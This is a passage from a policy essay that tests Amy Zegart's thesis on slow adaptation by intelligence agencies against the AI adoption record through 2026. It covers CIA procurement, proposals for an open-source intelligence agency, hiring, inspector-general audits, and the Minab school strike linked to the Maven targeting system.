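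The years after 2001 further complicate her comparison. Zegart credits the extra money with improvements against terrorism, including an expanded drone program and closer work between intelligence officers and soldiers. She also says it locked the agencies into fighting the last war. Both points suggest that what the agencies buy matters more than how much they spend in total, but the government keeps the breakdown of their spending secret. In *Intelligence in the Digital Age*, Elizabeth Kimber (2024), who spent 37 years in the CIA and ran its human intelligence operations, found a related gap in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*. She wanted the book to discuss how the intelligence community sets its collection priorities and budget requests.

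A more basic weakness is the thin evidence that the agencies are adapting poorly now. Zegart counted the reforms proposed before 9/11, but her 2023 chapter has no similar count for AI. She calls the agencies' efforts "piecemeal" and their progress slow, citing a 2020 congressional research report. She cites three publications for the claim that the agencies are not keeping pace with technology. She co-wrote one of them and served on the task force behind another. That task force concluded that the intelligence community "enters 2021 flatly behind the technology curve", according to Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

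Zegart could have tried to count how many of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's many recommendations were adopted. She advised the commission, and she told CTC that a lot of them were getting into the annual defense bills. That sounds better than the record of the 1990s, although an agency can comply with a new law and still work much as before.

### How far AI resembles terrorism

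AI is partly a new target for the agencies, as terrorism was, because they have to follow what China can do with it, but it is also a new way of working. Zegart told Stanford HAI that agencies can't just "add a little AI and stir". All eighteen agencies have their own custom-built technology, so someone has to label and join up their data before an AI system can search across it. Staff also have to accept that software will take over some tasks completely. She expects these demands to make adoption harder than it looks.

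Adopting AI could in one respect be easier for intelligence agencies than shifting their focus to terrorism was. Before 2001, an FBI agent who left criminal cases for intelligence work gave up the convictions that advanced careers. An analyst who uses AI to sort reports can keep doing the work they already value with less drudgery, so they have good reason to adopt it.

The agencies have not resisted technology in general, either. In 1960 an American spy satellite sent back the first pictures of the Soviet Union from space. In the 2021 essay, Zegart complained that money in the 1990s went to machines that could count Soviet warheads, when human spies would have been more useful against terrorists. The agencies' preference for technology was part of the problem she described. She answers that buying technology from outside requires different skills. She may well be right, but her study of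 9/11 offers little evidence about this.

The analogy is a better guide to whether agencies will adapt to AI than to whether they will adopt it. They could buy AI systems quickly and still use them to produce the same secret reports for the same readers. In mid-2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to move fast on AI and take "smart risks" (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). By Zegart's standard such a promise proves little, since Tenet told his staff in 1998 that they were at war with bin Laden and the CIA still failed to adapt before 9/11.

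Adopting AI quickly is also risky, which Zegart calls the "too much AI" problem. She fears that analysts will rely on what they can count and neglect an army's morale or a leader's mood. She also doubts that AI can help much when the future doesn't resemble the past. Her description dates from 2023 and fits programs that find patterns in figures and images better than it fits the language models of 2026, which also work with written reports. But language models have other faults. In a review of *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, Tyrrell (2025) warned that as national security staff rapidly adopt AI, its biases and invented answers could lead to flawed estimates. If so, some of the slowness Zegart criticizes may be sensible caution.

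In January 2024, Kimber thought the book already needed updating because ChatGPT and similar systems had appeared since its publication. She found its recommendations still valid and said the government had written many of them into new policies. Kimber, by then a vice president at Two Six Technologies, also wanted the government to buy new technology from industry more quickly.

Zegart admitted to CTC that she had focused too much on failures, and said she had therefore given the hunt for bin Laden a good deal of space in her new book. Analysts had assumed that he was in the mountains, well guarded and away from his family. They found him only after discarding all three assumptions. The case shows that people in these agencies can overcome fixed ideas. But it involved a single target that had top priority for years, so it provides little evidence about whether a whole agency can change how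 it works.

### A nineteenth agency

Zegart's main remedy is a new agency devoted to open-source intelligence. Because it would handle unclassified material, it could open offices in cities such as Austin and Seattle, where many engineers already live, and hire them without waiting for security clearances. Its staff could test AI tools on open data and pass the good ones on to the secret agencies. The staff could also work with groups such as Bellingcat, whose volunteer investigators showed that Russians were behind the 2014 downing of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine.

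She also wants agencies across the IC to recruit people in weeks or months and let them move in and out of government throughout their careers. She calls the goal "ambassadors, not lifers". Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), a policy brief she wrote, also recommends a national strategy for intelligence and technology and a commission on reform.

The idea of an open-source agency predates Zegart's campaign for one. Scott (2024), in *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency*, traces it to the 9/11 Commission. In 2024 the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published a debate on the options. It had assigned each speaker one to argue for, so their articles may overstate what they believe. Usher (2024), in *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency*, argued for a new agency, as Zegart does. In *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, Emily Harding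 argued for strengthening existing programs. Under this option, the CIA's Open Source Enterprise would lead a joint effort across the agencies, with more use of AI to translate and summarize open material. This would avoid the cost and delay of building an organization from scratch.

Brad Ahlskog of the Defense Intelligence Agency opposes the plan more directly. According to GovConWire's *'Everyone Is Using OSINT'*, he said a new agency would be very expensive and that people in every intelligence discipline already use open sources every day. He thinks it would be unwise to take this work away from the people who carry out the missions.

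The objection about cost is weak. The Washington Times (2024) reported an estimate that the agency would need 2,000 to 3,000 staff and a budget of a billion dollars or more. A billion dollars is about one percent of what the government spent on intelligence in 2022. The worry about moving the work away from its users is more serious. Usher's version of the agency partly addresses it, because it would at first collect and supply open data for the other agencies to analyze. Zegart replies that agencies can use open-source intelligence without making it a priority. She concedes that another agency makes coordination harder and says she was reluctant to recommend one. But she argues that air power did not get the attention it needed until the Air Force became a separate service after World War II.

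*Flawed by Design* gives a reason to doubt the comparison with the Air Force. The 1947 act that made the Air Force independent also created the CIA, which its rivals had weakened before it opened. The Air Force began with the army's planes and crews. An open-source agency would similarly need to take staff and money from existing agencies, and Zegart's theory predicts that those agencies would resist. The CIA could lose the Open Source Enterprise, which it runs, and the journal announced that a senior CIA official would write a reply to Usher.

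Something similar has already happened to a smaller organization. George Mason University's *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* (2025) recounts that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened an Open Source Center in 2005. Ten years later, the center moved into a CIA directorate and became the Open Source Enterprise. Zegart could take this as proof that OSINT needs a stronger institutional home, but it also suggests that keeping a new agency independent would be hard.

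Neither the 2023 chapter nor the testimony deals with this problem. Zegart's best answer might be that secret agencies would fight less hard over material they don't value. But if Ahlskog is right that they all use this material every day, they would have more reason to fight over it.

### Her position in 2026

Zegart now writes and talks more about the country's technology as a whole. In October 2026 she discussed it with Colin Kahl, the director of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, in an interview that Morgan (2026) summarized in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*. She worries that private companies increasingly hold the expertise in the most advanced technologies, and that the resulting blind spots could expose the United States to a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival such as China. In her theory, large reforms usually come only after such a shock.

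She and Kahl also discussed how the intelligence agencies can keep up and why advanced AI models need independent testing. In 2023 she had compared the companies' voluntary checks on their own models to students grading their own homework. She also argued that the capacity to mass-produce weapons such as drones may become a country's most credible deterrent. Zegart has a stake in this argument, since Stanford FSI's *Amy Zegart* lists her as a board member of Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, which makes military drones.

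Hiring remains one of her main concerns. In September 2026 she and Emerson Johnston published a report on American talent in science and engineering, which Stanford HAI summarizes as a warning that the country's advantages over China are narrowing rapidly. Faster security clearances could help the agencies recruit more American engineers, but they would not increase the number the country trains.

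## How the forecast compares with the agencies' record

What Zegart has written implies four expectations that outsiders can check, and each of them could turn out to be wrong.

| Expectation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI reaches analysts late | Analysts wait years for tools the public already has | Analysts get new commercial models within months |
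| OSINT stays subordinate to secret sources | Useful open information goes unread, and nobody senior is responsible for it | Analysts turn to open sources first, and OSINT gains money and rank |
| Technical hiring stays slow | Engineers give up waiting or go elsewhere for better pay | Agencies hire engineers in weeks and let them come and go |
| Leaders' declarations outrun practice | Staffing, training and promotion stay the same after the speech | They change in line with the speech |

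Audits deserve more weight here than announcements, because agency heads have more reason than auditors to report progress. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2023 gave inspectors general two years to audit how their agencies were carrying out its AI requirements, according to the Energy Department inspector general's audit, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024).

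### Commercial AI has reached some analysts quickly

The CIA took up language models faster than Zegart's argument would suggest. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by May 2024 a CIA official had told Fortune (2024) that the agency was evaluating and using practically all of the leading models, both commercial and open-source.

The CIA's Open Source Enterprise also built OSIRIS, which uses a language model to summarize large amounts of open-source material and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot. By October 2024 it had shared OSIRIS broadly with other agencies, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). The CIA doesn't regularly publish figures on how many analysts use the chatbot, so it's unclear whether wide access has led to heavy use.

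Other large agencies have also automated a good deal. In a June 2026 article, The Cipher Brief described National Security Agency software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, which lets analysts focus on the small share of intercepted messages that matter. Some AI-generated imagery products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

Smaller agencies look worse in the audits. Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) found that the Treasury's intelligence office had no AI capabilities more than two years after ChatGPT's release. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the FBI had taken "important initial steps" but that budget, hiring and retention problems were holding it back, according to FedScoop's *FBI's AI efforts face funding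 and workforce barriers, OIG finds*.

The FBI has since more than doubled the number of AI uses it declares, to 50 in the 2025 inventory, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. A "use" can be large or small, so the count is a poor measure of how many agents and analysts have the tools.

Factors other than size also slow agencies' adoption of AI. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries, was still building an agency-wide AI platform in August 2026, in a 90-day sprint. Major General Robert Kinney of the DIA said the difficulty of explaining how models reach their answers had "held us back" with certain tools, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO*. He pointed to rules across the intelligence community that require analysts to show where their information came from, so some of the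 delay is deliberate.

The first expectation holds for the DIA and the Treasury's office but not for the CIA. Zegart's theory explains why agencies in general should be slow, but it does little to explain why one should be years ahead of another.

### Open sources still lack a strong owner

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) has gained most visibly from AI. Randy Nixon argued that the new tools enabled OSINT to become "the INT of first resort", the kind analysts turn to first, though as a former director of the Open Source Enterprise he had reason to be hopeful.

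The Senate Intelligence Committee was more critical, complaining in its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) that the agencies had "struggled to identify and utilize open source data" on China's influence abroad. Open datasets already covered 20,985 Chinese development projects in 165 countries, and the committee had been pressing the agencies for several years to use such information. In its bill, the committee asked for a plan for a joint office to manage commercial satellite imagery but did not create the open-source agency that Zegart wants.

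The CIA's 2026 reorganization is harder to interpret. Director John Ratcliffe turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems and removed its open-source and offensive cyber duties. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe 2026), the published text of his speech, he announced that the cyber center had become a mission center, which is a promotion. He didn't mention where open-source work had gone. It may be better placed now, but if he wanted to raise its standing, the speech was an obvious chance to say so.

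### Hiring has the thinnest evidence

The best public evidence on hiring is the Justice Department audit. Kennedy and Perala (2024) report that the FBI struggled to recruit and keep technical staff, partly because private companies pay more, and that outdated data systems made AI harder to install. This supports Zegart's expectation but doesn't quite fit her explanation, because the auditors also blamed funding, which she thinks probably matters less than people assume.

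Recent legislation has done little about the agencies' hiring problem. The Senate committee's bill called for a review of whether people who have left the agencies could keep their security clearances current, which would make it easier for them to return from private industry. It had a section on recruiting biotechnology experts but none on AI experts. Ratcliffe's speech was about buying technology faster, but he set no target for hiring people faster.

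None of this shows how long an engineer now waits for a job. The expectation is plausible but unproven without comparable waiting times for, say, 2022 and 2026.

### What followed the declarations

Ratcliffe gave his speech on June 30, 2026, at a conference hosted by Amazon's cloud division. He promised to take "smart risks" and said that buying a major new technology used to take as long as 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security checks. He said the CIA now aims to finish most purchases within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year.

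Ratcliffe offered more than Tenet did when he declared war on bin Laden in a memo. The CIA announced new purchasing rules in a February press release (CIA, 2026) and has since opened an office to deal with companies. But the 400 purchases could include many small ones, and Ratcliffe gave no figure for an earlier six months. He also didn't say how many purchases met the target or how many officers use what the agency bought. He said little about training and nothing about promotion, which matters a great deal in Zegart's test.

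The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has less to show. In March 2026 it published *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort*, a list of eight efforts from its first year of modernization. Seven describe things the office had done. In the eighth, ODNI says it "is developing" the policy framework and standards needed to speed up AI adoption. Congress had called for AI policies and standards more than three years earlier, in the 2023 act. ODNI could build on ethics principles and interim guidance on buying large AI models that the agencies had already published, which are listed alongside the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*.

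That same week there was a dispute of the kind Zegart's theory predicts, in which both sides could say they were protecting innovation. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard wanted to take over management of In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture capital firm, and that the CIA resisted.

Congress's 2026 authorization act may eventually lead to the measurements that Zegart's forecast lacks. It requires ODNI and five large agencies, including the CIA and the DIA, to adopt common measures of how widely they use new technology and what difference it makes. They have 270 days to adopt them and must brief Congress within a year, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The Senate committee's version of the act would also apply civilian agencies' rules on buying AI to the IC and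 set requirements for high-impact systems.

Collins (2026) reported in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also ordered the agencies to buy AI faster. According to the same report, the National Security Agency planned a reorganization with a new AI center, due to be fully running in January 2027. Zegart would count the reorganization as adaptation only if the new center changes how the agency works.

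### Faster tools and older procedures

The strongest evidence against Zegart comes from the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the Army still teaches, as doctrine, that a corps headquarters can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, while American forces in Iran were handling more than 1,000. He attributed the increase to a complete rethinking of the process, which Zegart says large organizations find hard.

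His comparison overstates the gain from the new methods because it compares one headquarters with a whole campaign. His own total of 13,000 targets in 38 days comes to about 340 a day. Even so, that is a big change in how a large organization works, and it took less than a decade.

Defenders of Zegart can reply that agencies acquire AI tools faster than they change the procedures around them. The Cipher Brief's article makes this case for intelligence analysis. An analyst may get machine-generated connections in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, a source check and a manager's approval. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to be an everyday "co-worker" within a few years, but analysts are still experimenting with how to check and cite its work. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, but it describes well the difference between adopting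 a tool and adapting to it.

The reply preserves her theory by changing the forecast. An agency that buys AI quickly but keeps its old procedures is not slow to adopt it, and its problems will differ from those of an agency with no AI.

One such problem is that an analyst in a hurry may give a language model's text more weight than the evidence justifies, because the model writes as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. If the model also writes the first draft, junior analysts may miss out on the arguments with senior colleagues that teach them to judge evidence.

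*Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, summarizes an April 2026 conference where former officials and researchers raised similar worries. Rebecca Hersman, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said models tend not to flag gaps in their knowledge. She also thought that policymakers who find the agencies' reports opaque might consult their own chatbots. Amy McAuliffe, of the University of Notre Dame, said no model in government or industry could yet explain its reasoning adequately. Kinney says the DIA must be able to explain how a model reached its answer. If McAuliffe and Kinney are both right, the DIA can't use today's models for a good deal of analysis, however fast it can buy them.

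### The school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System shows what can happen when agencies adopt AI quickly with weak checks. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. It also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarize documents. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

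One of the places hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. At least one American missile struck the school, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

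Only press reports, most of them based on unnamed officials, describe what went wrong before the strike. The building stood inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives this account, based on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officers had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency".

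Reports conflict on how much AI had to do with it. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed human analysts. They thought the base had probably been on a target list people had compiled over decades, and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. By September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) was reporting that the unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

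According to EconoTimes, retired Army general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Most of these accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left a wrong entry in the database, Maven could have recommended a target based on it, and a person could have approved the strike without checking.

Much of this story fits Zegart's work closely. Like al-Mihdhar's visa, the analyst's note was a fact that one part of the government held and another part needed. Officials also knew about the weakness, yet it went unfixed for years, which meets her definition of an adaptation failure. Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the DIA's database of foreign military information did not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, was running about a year late by October 2024, according to Defense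 One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024).

The neglect of open sources also fits the forecast. An internet search could have found the school. Air Force Times noted that it had its own website and was active on social media, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings.

The military adopted Maven quickly and used it on a huge scale, which a forecast of slow adoption does not account for. The system could propose targets much faster than the DIA could correct its records. Stanley said that across the whole campaign, intelligence staff working by hand could not keep 1,000 targets a day up to date, and he proposed more automation. That might help, since software could compare the target list with public maps, but only if someone asks for that feature. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries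 rarely ask for such features. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards.

It is hard to say whether a slower military would have spared the school. If the building was already on an old list, officers might have chosen it for the first day without any AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people with no AI involved. But speed does leave less time to check each target, and the Pentagon has since moved toward faster targeting. In June 2026 it revised its principles to let AI take the first step in selecting targets while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026).

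### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy distorts this record in both directions. Inspectors general published their audits of intelligence offices at Treasury, Energy and Justice, but much of the work on the large defense agencies is classified. On February 10, 2026, eighteen days before the Minab strike, inspectors general completed an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. A notice from the Pentagon's inspector general gives the report's title and marks it as classified. The public audits may therefore overrepresent small offices that are behind, and omit both the successes and the worst problems of the large agencies.

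The agencies' successes are no easier to check. Ratcliffe said that CIA technology found an American airman shot down over Iran, but he did not say what the technology was or whether it involved AI. Outsiders also can't see how often analysts accept a model's draft unchanged, how often they catch its mistakes, or whether reports written with AI are more accurate than those written without it.
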